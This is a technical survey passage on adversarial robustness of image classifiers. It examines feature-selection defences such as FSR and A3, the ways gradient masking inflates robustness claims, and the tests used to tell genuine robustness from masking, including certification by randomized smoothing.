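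CCA differs from the five defences in ways that could matter. The five work on top of a network that is robust without them, whereas Ozfatura and colleagues trained their networks with the mask or with compressed images. That training may have produced activations that CCA can really repair, or a network that is weaker than the plain network when CCA fails. CCA can also change a label, so the argument that settles the anti-adversary layer's case doesn't apply to it.

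The shortcut that worked on hedge defence would take little compute to try on CCA. One could make adversarial examples against a version with two or three steps and test them on the full ten-step version. Until someone runs such a test, CCA's true robust accuracy seems more likely to be near or below the 47% of plain adversarial training than near 63%.

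## Feature-selection defences from 2023 to 2026

Several newer defences select features with a small trained module instead of a search at test time. They add little computation, and full AutoAttack results have been published for some of them, but not for LM-CCA. Most of their gains under AutoAttack are between one and three points.

### Correcting activations instead of removing them

An activation that an attack has changed may still carry some information about the true class. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore try to correct such activations. Their module, FSR, sits after the last residual block of a ResNet-18. A small network gives each number in the block's output $f$ a robustness score $r$, and a steep function turns the score into a mask value between 0 and 1. Training adds random noise to the mask. At test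 time the noise is fixed and cancels out, which leaves

$$m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

The mask splits the output into a robust part, $m\otimes f$, and a non-robust part, $(1-m)\otimes f$, where ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. A second network, $R$, computes a correction from the non-robust part. During training, an auxiliary classifier has to predict the true class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part. It also has to predict the true class from the corrected non-robust part.

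The module then adds the two parts together again. Since $m$ and $1-m$ sum to 1, its output is

$$\tilde f=f+(1-m)\otimes R\big((1-m)\otimes f\big).$$

FSR passes on the original activations plus a correction that can't be negative, because $R$ ends in a ReLU, so it removes nothing directly. In the five-channel picture of a cat, FSR couldn't lower channels 4 and 5, which caused most of the drop in the margin, but it could raise channels 1 and 2 back to their clean values. The margin would then go from −0.25 to 0.22, just enough for the label "cat". In a real network, the classifier trains together with the module and can adapt its weights to these corrections.

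Kim and colleagues trained with PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested at the same budget. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, without → with FSR (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.02 → 81.46 | 48.22 → 52.47 | 44.11 → 46.41 |
| TRADES | 86.31 → 84.49 | 50.74 → 52.27 | 46.81 → 48.45 |
| MART | 82.73 → 83.28 | 50.88 → 54.80 | 44.27 → 46.55 |

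The AutoAttack gains are between 1.6 and 2.3 points. With ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points, more than robust accuracy rose.

Selection contributes less than half of that 2.3-point gain. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.47% when Kim and colleagues trained the module to correct the whole output without separating it, and 44.96% when they kept the separation but passed on only the robust part. Selection therefore adds 0.9 points whether it is combined with correction or added to plain adversarial training on its own. Differences this small could change if the networks were trained again.

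Kim, Cho and colleagues also tried correcting a random subset of the activations (*Supplementary Materials*, 2023). They counted an image as robust only if it was still classified correctly under FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and Carlini-Wagner. By that measure, accuracy was 45.51% for plain adversarial training, 46.77% with the random subset and 48.34% with the learned one. Correcting only the smallest activations gave 46.42%, which is further evidence that an activation's size is a poor guide to its reliability.

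A hard mask of zeros and ones removed almost all of the gain, leaving accuracy under AutoAttack at 44.26%. Kim and colleagues chose the soft mask partly to avoid gradient masking, but at τ = 0.1 it is nearly a step function. The slope of $m$ is 2.5 at a score of 0, 0.07 at a score of 0.5 and 0.0005 at a score of 1. When the scores are not close to zero, an attacker can therefore learn little from the gradient about how to change the mask. An attacker could try a larger τ on the backward pass, an approach similar to BPDA.

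Their three masking checks don't cover this. Accuracy fell with more PGD steps and with larger budgets, as it should. Black-box attacks should also do less damage than white-box ones, and with FSR they did. But on the plain network, the black-box attack NAttack left accuracy at 39.55%, below the 44.11% under AutoAttack. A plain adversarially trained network has no module that could mislead AutoAttack, so the two tests probably differed in some setting. FSR's 13.1-point gain under NAttack is therefore less reliable than its 2.3-point gain under AutoAttack.

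### A retest with smaller gains

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, the paper on a later module called A3, retested FSR and six other methods using their official code. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.64 points with adversarial training, 0.52 with TRADES and 0.28 with MART. Across all 18 combinations of training method, network and dataset, which also covered CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, FSR's average gain was only 0.2 points, and it lowered accuracy in four. CAS and CIFS scored below the network without a module in all 18.

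A3 competes with these methods, so its developers may have put less effort into tuning them. But Kim and colleagues, who were promoting a different method, also found no real gain from CAS or CIFS under AutoAttack. They measured robust accuracy of 44.23% for CAS and 43.94% for CIFS, against 44.11% for plain adversarial training.

### Amplifying and attenuating channels

A3 stands for activation amplification and attenuation. It starts from the channel averages after the last block of a ResNet-18, multiplies them by a learned matrix and turns the result into a soft mask with one value per channel. Let $s_1$ be the total size of all the activations and $s_2$ the total for the marked channels. The module computes

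$$f_m=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

and multiplies the marked channels by $1-f_m$ and the others by $f_m$. If $s_1$ is 1,000 and the marked channels account for half of it, $f_m$ is 0.90, so the marked channels keep 10% of their size and the others 90%. If they account for only a tenth, the figures are 33% and 67%.

Flipping a sign in the formula makes the module amplify channels instead, scaling marked channels by $1+f_m$ and the rest by $2-f_m$. Training uses the amplified version as a negative example. One added loss applies whenever the attenuated network does worse on an attacked image than the amplified network does on the clean one. A second loss pulls the attenuated logits for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified logits. At test time the module only attenuates.

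Adding A3 to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28% at a budget of 8/255. The gain was 2.3 points with TRADES and 1.4 with MART. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, adding A3 to adversarial training raised accuracy from 48.18% to 51.62%. A3 improved accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 points, making it the most consistent method in the comparison.

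However, most of the gain doesn't come from changing activations at test time. The developers took the trained ResNet-18 and tested it with the module in several modes:

| Module at test time | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plain adversarial training* | 85.04 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| Switched off | 85.11 | 48.87 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| Amplifies | 84.16 | 47.81 | 50.69 | 45.92 |
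| Removes the marked channels | 85.04 | 48.27 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
| Attenuates (default) | 84.37 | 57.01 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

With the module switched off, the network kept 2.4 of the 3.0 points it had gained under AutoAttack and had slightly higher clean accuracy. Training with the extra losses had made the network itself more robust. Removing the marked channels altogether was slightly worse than leaving them alone, so hard selection didn't help here either.

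Switching the module on raises accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD-100, but by only 0.7 under Carlini-Wagner and 0.6 under AutoAttack. The module mostly weakens PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and only slightly reduces the number of adversarial examples that the stronger attacks find.

One possible reason is that the network is less confident with A3. Its average confidence in its correct predictions on clean images is 71%, compared with 84% without A3. When confidence is low, several wrong classes have noticeable probabilities. The cross-entropy gradient then pushes up all of their logits, although the attacker needs only one to overtake the true class. An attack on the margin avoids this by targeting only the strongest wrong class.

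### What A3's masking checks can detect

The appendix to the A3 paper contains three checks like those for FSR. Accuracy under PGD fell as the number of steps grew from 1 to 200 and as the perturbation budget grew from 2/255 to 64/255. Square, the black-box part of AutoAttack, lowered accuracy less than the other three parts. The developers also point out that the gap between the networks with and without A3 stays steady as the number of steps increases. But that gap is 9.5 points under both PGD-20 and PGD-100, three times the gap under AutoAttack. It can stay steady because PGD has the same difficulty at any number of steps.

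None of the checks includes an attack on the mask. One test that takes little compute would be to make perturbations with the module switched off and transfer them to the complete network. The mask also uses random noise, and the paper doesn't say whether the noise is fixed at test time, as it is in FSR. If it varies, the attack should average over several draws.

Early stopping might achieve much of the gain from FSR and A3 without an added module. Both methods train for 100 epochs, and neither paper mentions early stopping. Under AutoAttack, their plain networks score about 44%, while FSR scores 46.41% and A3 scores 47.28%. Bai and colleagues measured 46.58% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint, although the training settings differ, so the comparison isn't exact.

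### Channel selection without adversarial training

A much larger gain comes from a method that trains without adversarial examples. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint*, assume that a correct prediction depends on the relative sizes of a layer's activations. They average each channel to one number and define the layer's feature pattern as

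$$p=\frac{h-\bar h}{s_h},$$

where $h$ is the list of channel averages, $\bar h$ their mean and $s_h$ their standard deviation. Multiplying all activations by the same number leaves the pattern unchanged.

Training adds random noise to the image, sets a random subset of channels to zero, and penalises the distance between the pattern at a later layer and a learned pattern for the true class. "Consistency" here means agreement with the class pattern, whereas Ozfatura and colleagues measured how much an activation changes under attack. At test time there is no noise, mask or extra computation.

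With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report 65.58% accuracy under PGD and 62.84% under AutoPGD for a WideResNet-28-10 with 88.64% clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training scored 50.71% under PGD. In an ablation on VGG-16, the complete method reached 74.37%, and the results without one of its parts were surprising:

| Training of VGG-16 | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
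| Ordinary | 93.21 | 0.00 |
| Noise only | 92.08 | 0.11 |
| Channel selection only | 91.38 | 17.62 |
| Pattern loss only | 92.64 | 2.82 |
| All three | 89.42 | 74.37 |
| All three, with dropout in place of channel selection | 87.63 | 3.07 |
| All three, with FGSM examples in place of noise | 82.21 | 46.17 |

Hu and colleagues label the 74.37% as an $\ell_2$ result in this ablation, where the budget is 0.5, but as an $\ell_\infty$ result in another table. As an $\ell_\infty$ result, it would be nearly as high as that of the best model on RobustBench, which is a far larger network. Even as an $\ell_2$ result, it is higher than the 70.90% that Ilyas and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

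Dropout also sets random channels to zero, but it divides the remaining ones by the share it keeps. If it keeps 80%, it multiplies them by 1.25. Hu and colleagues say the result collapses to 3.07% with dropout because the pattern loss then acts on scaled features instead of the original ones. But the pattern is designed to ignore scale, so a constant factor should have little effect on that loss.

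The factor does matter at test time, because dropout uses it to keep the average activation the same in training and testing. Without it, activations are about 1.25 times as large at test time as in training. Ten selections in a row could make the logits about nine times as large if nothing in between rescaled them. The network might then be so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it did in the ballot classifiers. This is a hypothesis, and normalisation layers could weaken the effect, but it would explain why channel selection alone raised accuracy under PGD to 17.62% and why dropout, which corrects the scale, removed nearly all of the gain.

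Hu and colleagues checked for vanishing gradients by averaging the size of the input gradient over images. For VGG-16 the average was 0.97, compared with 0.38 for ordinary training. But the average would also be 0.97 if the gradient were zero on the 89% of images that the network classifies correctly and about 9 on the rest. The share of images with a zero gradient would be more informative.

Another of their checks is that black-box attacks should be weaker than white-box ones. Their transferred PGD perturbations were weaker, leaving the WideResNet with 71.98% accuracy. But PIM, a black-box attack that changes patches of the image, lowered its accuracy to 57.95%, well below the results for both white-box attacks. PIM also lowered the accuracy of plain adversarial training to 19.36%, so its settings may not be comparable with those of PGD.

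Hu and colleagues' main results don't include the full AutoAttack or an attack aimed at the method's assumptions. They averaged PGD's gradient over ten draws, but this adds nothing because the network isn't random at test time. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD would test the scaling hypothesis in minutes, and AutoAttack's DLR loss doesn't depend on their scale by design. Until someone runs these tests, the 65.58% and the 74.37% are weak evidence of robustness. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has no theoretical support.

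### Masks from saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's prediction. In *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) masked training images in three ways using maps from Grad-CAM, a common method that weights a layer's channels by the gradient of the class score. They then retrained a small convolutional network on each set of images, without adversarial training. In one set, they blurred the less important regions. In another, they removed regions that the small network relied on but a ResNet-50 didn't.

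Blurring gave the largest reported improvement under PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with blurring was 10.06% at a budget of 0.01 and 9.89% at 0.10, compared with 8.97% and 0% without masking. These accuracies are no better than guessing, and neither is the accuracy of about 1% on CIFAR-100. With the masks that compared two networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 0% at every budget from 0.02 up. These results don't show any useful robustness.

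Saliency masks may help more when used in adversarial training. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) compares several sources of masks for a WideResNet-28-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.56% with Grad-CAM masks from a frozen network and 56.10% with masks from SAM, a large model that outlines objects. Better outlines seem to help, but SAM adds knowledge from outside the classifier and its training set, so the 1.5-point difference doesn't measure how well a network can select its own features.

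### Other rules for choosing features

Some methods change the selection rule instead of the source of the mask. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) separates features by spatial frequency, because attacks mostly affect the high frequencies, which represent fine detail. A three-layer network corrects the high-frequency part and adds it back to the rest, much as FSR does with its non-robust part.

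*Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) randomly resamples the statistics of a layer's features during both training and testing. The model's outputs vary from run to run, so an attacker has to average over many draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against stochastic activation pruning.

*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) selects input features and judges stability by the loss. For an input $x$ with label $y$, it defines sensitivity as

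$$S_\rho(x,y)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)-L(f(x),y)\big].$$

Training includes an approximation of this worst perturbation while the network gradually drops inputs, which favours features whose contribution to the prediction stays stable. This addresses a weakness of the oracle's σ, which treats a shift in an activation the same whether or not it affects the label.

Researchers have also used feature selection against attackers outside image recognition. Meymani and Razavi-Far describe WAFS, a method that searches for a set of input features that gives both high accuracy and high robustness. Its developers report that it resists evasion better than ordinary feature selection in spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files. Attackers in these settings change words or file properties, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to pixel changes of 8/255.

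### Size of the gain and strength of the test

The largest gains for these defences come from PGD alone. The table compares four of them with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using their developers' own figures:

| Defence | Network | Gain under PGD (points) | Gain under AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSR | ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| A3 | ResNet-18 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature pattern consistency | WideResNet-28-10 | 14.9 | not reported |
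| LM-CCA | ResNet-18 | 16.1 | not reported |

Four defences are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than how they were tested. A3 provides stronger evidence, because its gain shrinks by two thirds when AutoAttack replaces PGD-20 on the same network and test images.

The retest by A3's developers includes eight methods on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Six of them, including A3, gained less under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, and none gained more than 3.0 points under AutoAttack. The other two were FPCM, which adjusts features by frequency, and RiFT, a fine-tuning method. FPCM gained 0.8 points under PGD-20 and 1.9 under AutoAttack. PGD can therefore also understate a gain, but all the large errors in this comparison were overstatements.

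Even the gains that remain under AutoAttack only slightly narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, A3 reduced the gap from 40.8 to 37.1 points. FSR reduced it from 40.9 to 35.1 points, but 3.6 points of that reduction came from lower clean accuracy.

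## How to tell genuine robustness from gradient masking

Most tests for gradient masking check for results that a working attack couldn't produce, such as accuracy that rises when the attacker gets a larger budget. Such a result shows that the measurement is wrong. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust, because an attack can miss adversarial examples without producing any of these results.

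### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were claimed, but not proven, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The researchers' checklist of five warning signs is the best known, though they say it may not cover every case.

One sign of gradient masking is that a single-step attack such as FGSM lowers accuracy more than an iterative one such as PGD. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so if PGD is less effective, it has probably become stuck. This test only works if PGD can reach the edge of the ε-ball. Five steps of ε/10 cover only half that distance, so FGSM might be more effective even when the network's gradients are good.

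A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is also suspicious, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. But some defences hinder both kinds of attack, so they can pass this check without being robust. The network with CAS passed, with 83% accuracy under the black-box attack NAttack and 49% under the white-box attack PGD-20, but a stronger white-box attack removed its advantage over plain adversarial training.

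An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. A budget of 0.5 is enough to test this, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives them all the same label, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. Any higher figure at this budget means the attack failed.

Random search shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the ball. If any of these is misclassified for an image on which PGD failed, PGD isn't working properly. If none is, we learn very little, as a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 shows. If all 3,072 pixel weights have the same size $w$, the best attack lowers the margin by $3072\,\epsilon w$. Uniform random noise changes it by about $32\,\epsilon w$, and the most damaging of 100,000 draws lowers it by about $136\,\epsilon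 w$, or 4% of what the best attack achieves.

Finally, a larger budget should make the attack more successful, since it allows every perturbation the smaller budget does. This check can detect an attack that doesn't move the input at all, but not one that moves it in a poor direction, because a longer step in that direction usually still does more damage.

Developers sometimes complete the checklist without running all the tests. Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, report that their training method for spiking networks passes all five. For random search, however, they only point out that FGSM and PGD still find adversarial examples, which doesn't establish whether random points succeed on the images where those attacks fail. Their main PGD attack also uses only seven steps. In a spiking network, a neuron's output is a step function of its internal state,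 so an attacker needs an approximate gradient. Testing several approximations would therefore be more informative than the checklist.

When a stronger attack lowers accuracy less than a weaker one, gradient masking is a possible cause, but this can be a false alarm. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that locates and labels objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD reduced its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detectors, by 92.0%, while a stronger attack, APGD with 100 steps, reduced it by only 89.4%. But both attacks were designed to lower the network's total confidence in its detections, not its precision. APGD was better at this, removing 89.0% of the detections compared with PGD's 29.0%. The lesson for image classifiers is to check whether the attack's own loss rises with more steps, as well as whether accuracy falls.

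### Checking the gradient directly

A tester can also examine the gradient itself. Its size shows whether it vanishes or explodes, but not whether it points in a useful direction. For that, one can compare the gradient with changes in the loss that don't depend on it. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $\eta$ a small step. The gradient predicts the slope of the loss along $v$, and two evaluations of the loss measure it:

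$$\Delta_v=\left|\,v^\top\nabla_x L(x,y)-\frac{L(x+\eta v,y)-L(x-\eta v,y)}{2\eta}\,\right|.$$

This is called a finite-difference check. A small $\Delta_v$ means that the gradient correctly describes the loss very close to $x$.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, used this check on a defence for ImageNet classifiers. DRIFT passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, before an unchanged classifier. Training makes the gradients through the different filters point in different directions, so that an attack on one filter is less likely to work on the others. On a ViT-B/16, the gradient had a median length of 1.67, and 90% of the values lay between 0.44 and 5.72. For ten random directions per image, they report these differences:

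| Step η | Median $\Delta_v$ | Mean $\Delta_v$ | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.0118 | 0.0263 |
| 0.001 | 0.0077 | 0.0123 | 0.0251 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0048 | 0.0157 | 0.0411 |

Guesmi and Shafique conclude that the gradients are informative, but their check couldn't have distinguished a good gradient from a useless one. At its usual input size, a ViT-B/16 receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A random direction in a space this large is almost at right angles to the gradient, so if the gradient has length 1.67, the slope along a random direction is typically about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.004$. If the software had wrongly returned a zero gradient, $\Delta_v$ would also have been about 0.004, and the reported differences are no smaller than that. Choosing $v$ along the gradient would fix this, because the expected slope would then be 1.67 and an error of 0.005 would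 be negligible.

The step is also too short to show how the model behaves at the distances an attacker can reach. At η = 0.01, the average pixel value changes by about 0.00003, while the attacker may change each one by up to 4/255, or about 0.016. In the three-activation example of k-winners-take-all, a finite difference at the starting point with a step of 0.005 gives −2, the same as the gradient, so the gradient passes the check. With a step of 0.03, the attacker's whole budget in that example, the slope is about +120.

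A plot of the loss around an image can reveal such jumps, as it did when Tramèr and colleagues examined k-winners-take-all. Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss along two random directions and found a smooth, nearly flat surface, with the loss varying by at most 0.00005. But their plot extends only 3/255 in each direction, measured as the Euclidean (L2) length of the whole change, and an attacker who changes every pixel by 4/255 moves about 500 times as far. The plot therefore shows only that nothing unusual happens very close to the image. A plot that covered the full budget, with one axis along the attack's path, would be more informative.

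Guesmi and Shafique's own results show how little these checks had ruled out. Their main adaptive attacks averaged the gradient over five random draws per step. With more draws, the accuracy of the same ViT-B/16 fell sharply:

| Budget | 5 draws (%) | 10 draws (%) | 20 draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96 | 77.20 | 76.14 |
| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
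| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

At 4/255, accuracy still fell by almost six points between 10 and 20 draws, so 38.57% is probably too high as well. An attacker may not need random draws. If the network chooses among four filters with equal probability, the attacker can compute all four gradients and take their exact average.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) weakened the attack. On a ResNet-v2, PGD left 53.78% accuracy when it used the filters' exact gradients and 60.19% when it treated the filters as the identity function on the backward pass. BPDA is useful when the exact gradient is missing or misleading, but a tester should report the lower of the two accuracies.

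### More steps, more restarts and other losses

Running an attack for more steps shows whether it stopped too early, and running it from more random starts shows whether the result depends on where it began. If neither changes the accuracy, the attack has converged, but perhaps on a poor solution. The network that Fu and colleagues trained with heavy label smoothing had 73% accuracy under PGD-40 and almost none under an attack with better starting points.

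*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually thorough convergence test. Its method, Adv-DPNP, is a form of adversarial training in which the final classifier's weights also act as the class centres. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 53.33% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 52.53% under 100 and 52.45% under 500. The average loss rose only from 1.238 to 1.258. Using twenty random starts instead of one lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Attacking with Adv-DPNP's own training loss instead of cross-entropy changed accuracy by 0.3 points.

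AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 49.18%, so over 3% of the test images had adversarial examples that 500 steps of PGD didn't find. This difference doesn't by itself suggest masking, because AutoAttack also beats PGD on plain adversarially trained networks. It is more useful to ask whether the added defence makes the difference larger:

| Network | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Difference (points) |
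|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | 52.75 | 48.20 | 4.55 |
| Adv-DPNP | 53.68 | 49.18 | 4.50 |
| Plain, trained by FSR's developers | 48.22 | 44.11 | 4.11 |
| FSR | 52.47 | 46.41 | 6.06 |
| Plain, trained by A3's developers | 47.51 | 44.28 | 3.23 |
| A3 | 57.01 | 47.28 | 9.73 |

PGD used 100 steps for the A3 pair and 20 for the others. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is no larger for Adv-DPNP than for plain adversarial training, which makes its one-point gain more credible. With A3, the gap triples, so the added module clearly makes PGD less effective. This comparison only works if AutoAttack is reliable on the network, which is doubtful for defences that run a search or make random choices at test time.

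### Zero gradients without any defence

Changing the attack's loss is one of the easiest tests for gradient masking. Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of model on two sets of ballot images, giving twelve undefended classifiers. At a budget of 255/255, accuracy should be zero, but under APGD with cross-entropy it stayed well above zero for five of the twelve, all convolutional networks, because the classifiers' confidence alone masked the gradient. With the margin loss, accuracy fell to zero for all twelve.

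The two losses gave almost the same results at every budget for the support vector machines and for CaiT, one of the two kinds of vision transformer. We would expect this agreement if the gradients were sound, although both losses could also fail for a shared reason. The results for Twins, the other kind, show why testers should compare losses at small budgets too. When Twins was trained with ambiguous marks, its accuracy at 4/255 was 24.3% under cross-entropy but 1.1% under the margin loss, although both attacks reduced it to zero at 8/255.

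Gradient masking can affect only some of the images. In a small convolutional network trained only on clear bubbles, all 500 filled bubbles had a zero gradient at PGD's first step, but none of the 500 empty ones did. With a perturbation limit of 255/255, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at exactly 50%. The average gradient length over all images would have looked normal, but counting the zero gradients in each class would have exposed the problem.

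The test with an unlimited budget can also cast doubt on correct results. A VGG-16 trained with ambiguous marks had similar accuracy at 16/255 under cross-entropy (49.2%) and the margin loss (49.5%), and both attacks reduced it to zero at 64/255. Cross-entropy failed only at 255/255, where it left accuracy at 45.3%. Someone who saw only that last figure would have reason to distrust the correct results at smaller budgets.

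Higher numerical precision might make the cross-entropy attack work without changing the loss. 64-bit arithmetic can easily represent the tiny probabilities that 32-bit arithmetic loses in these classifiers, and PGD needs only the gradient's sign. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be an easy check to add for a defence that produces large logits.

### Transferred attacks and attacks on single components

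If a defence adds a component to an existing network, a tester can craft adversarial images against the network without that component, then run them on the defended network. The defence can't mask the gradients used to make these images, because they don't pass through it. If the images reduce the defended network's accuracy more than a white-box attack on it does, the white-box attack is faulty.

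The measured accuracy depends on which images are used, because AutoAttack's output includes unchanged images. Croce and colleagues measured this effect on the neural ODE layer, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The defence had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's output, seven points more than the static model, but 52.2% on the highest-loss images from APGD. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 66.8% on AutoAttack's output and 58.2% on the APGD images.

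High accuracy on transferred images doesn't establish robustness, because a defence may resist them only because its weaknesses differ from the static model's. DRIFT's ViT-B/16 had 74.66% accuracy at 4/255 when PGD attacked only the unchanged classifier, almost twice its accuracy under the attack with 20 draws.

Attacking a single component helps when that component can determine the label, as the first module did in CAS. The attacker maximises the component's own loss, then tests the resulting images on the complete network. This gives misleading results if the component hardly affects the label, so a tester has to attack each component and keep the worst result for every image. Testing a feature-selection defence requires attacking whatever chooses the features, even if it produces no class scores. For a mask, one possible loss is the total change in the margin when the selected channels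 are removed.

### Testing the attack instead of the defence

The checks so far infer a problem from the accuracy or the gradient. One can also inspect the attack while it runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six indicators that software can compute automatically:

| Indicator | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or missing |
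| Unstable predictions | The loss changes when the same image is evaluated again |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns another image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving when the attack stops |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools the model it was computed on, but not the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget |

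Each indicator has a matching remedy, such as averaging over random draws when predictions are unstable or running more steps when optimisation is incomplete. Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators and remedies to more than 15 models from three application areas and found that they could diagnose and improve earlier evaluations.

Silent success is especially relevant to hard masks. Suppose PGD finds an adversarial example at step 12, but the mask then switches and the label is correct again by step 20. Software that checks only the last image counts this as a failed attack. The attack can save the most damaging image from all 20 steps without taking extra steps. *Less is More* doesn't say which image the attack on LM-CCA returned.

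The indicators can't detect every failure. In the one-pixel example of CCA, PGD moves steadily to the edge of the ball, the loss rises and then levels off, and there is no randomness. Nothing looks wrong, but an adversarial example exists in the other direction.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a more direct test, in which the tester plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. It works as follows:

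1. Take a test image and draw random points well inside its ε-ball. Label these points and the image itself "class 0".
2. Draw at least one point near the edge of the ball and label it "class 1".
3. Keep the defended network up to its last layer, and train a new linear classifier on its features to separate the two classes.
4. Attack the image with the original attack. An image with the label "class 1" certainly exists within the budget, so a good attack should find one.

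Repeating this for many images gives a success rate. If the attack often fails, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. For 11 of them, the original evaluation failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had broken these defences passed.

The test is useful because it doesn't require a stronger attack, and it would suit LM-CCA well. The tester could keep the network, the search and the mask, replace only the final classifier, and check whether PGD-20 finds the planted images. The tester should also try random search on the same task, because the test is too easy if random search readily finds a planted image.

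Again, passing the test is not proof, because the new classifier may be easier to attack than the old one. In the one-pixel CCA example, shifts below 0.3 produce reference images one budget lower, and shifts above 0.3 produce them one budget higher. Suppose the tester labels shifts from −0.3 to 0.2 "class 0" and plants a "class 1" example at 0.9. Their reference positions are −1.3 to −0.8 and 1.9, so a linear classifier puts the boundary about halfway across the gap, at 0.55. PGD now moves upwards from 0. Once it passes 0.3, the reference position jumps above 1.3 and the attack succeeds. On the original classifier, the same attack moves downwards and misses the adversarial example at 0.4. The same could happen in a real network, although its features are far more complicated.

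### What a certificate adds

Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, provides such a proof for any classifier that labels an image by voting over copies of it with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Suppose the classifier $f$ gives the top label to a share $p$ of all noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$ in $\ell_2$, the centre of the noise moves by $r$ too. The worst possible classifier is one whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary in the attacker's direction. Even then, the share of votes for the top label is at least

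$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the label can't change within a distance of 0.58. The calculation uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate this distance. The tester can't evaluate every noisy copy, so they estimate a cautious lower limit for $p$ from a sample. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

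Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, which votes over noisy copies of the image, not for the original network. The guarantee also suits the $\ell_2$ norm much better than the $\ell_\infty$ budgets used for most feature-selection defences. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest $\ell_2$ distance that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The corners of the 8/255 ball on CIFAR-10 are 1.74 away from the image, so covering that ball requires σ of at least 0.46, almost half the brightness range. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corners are 6.09 away and σ would have to be about 1.6, which would leave hardly anything of the picture.

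Guesmi and Shafique compare published certified accuracies with DRIFT's accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack. For a ResNet-50 at a radius of 1, the smoothed network's certified accuracy is 45% and DRIFT's accuracy under attack is 55.34%. At a radius of 3, the figures are 20% and 27.45%. They warn that the two kinds of figure aren't equivalent guarantees, so the comparison can't show which network is more robust. At a radius of 1, the smoothed network classifies at least 45% of the images correctly under any attack, while DRIFT classifies at most 55.34% correctly under the strongest possible attack.

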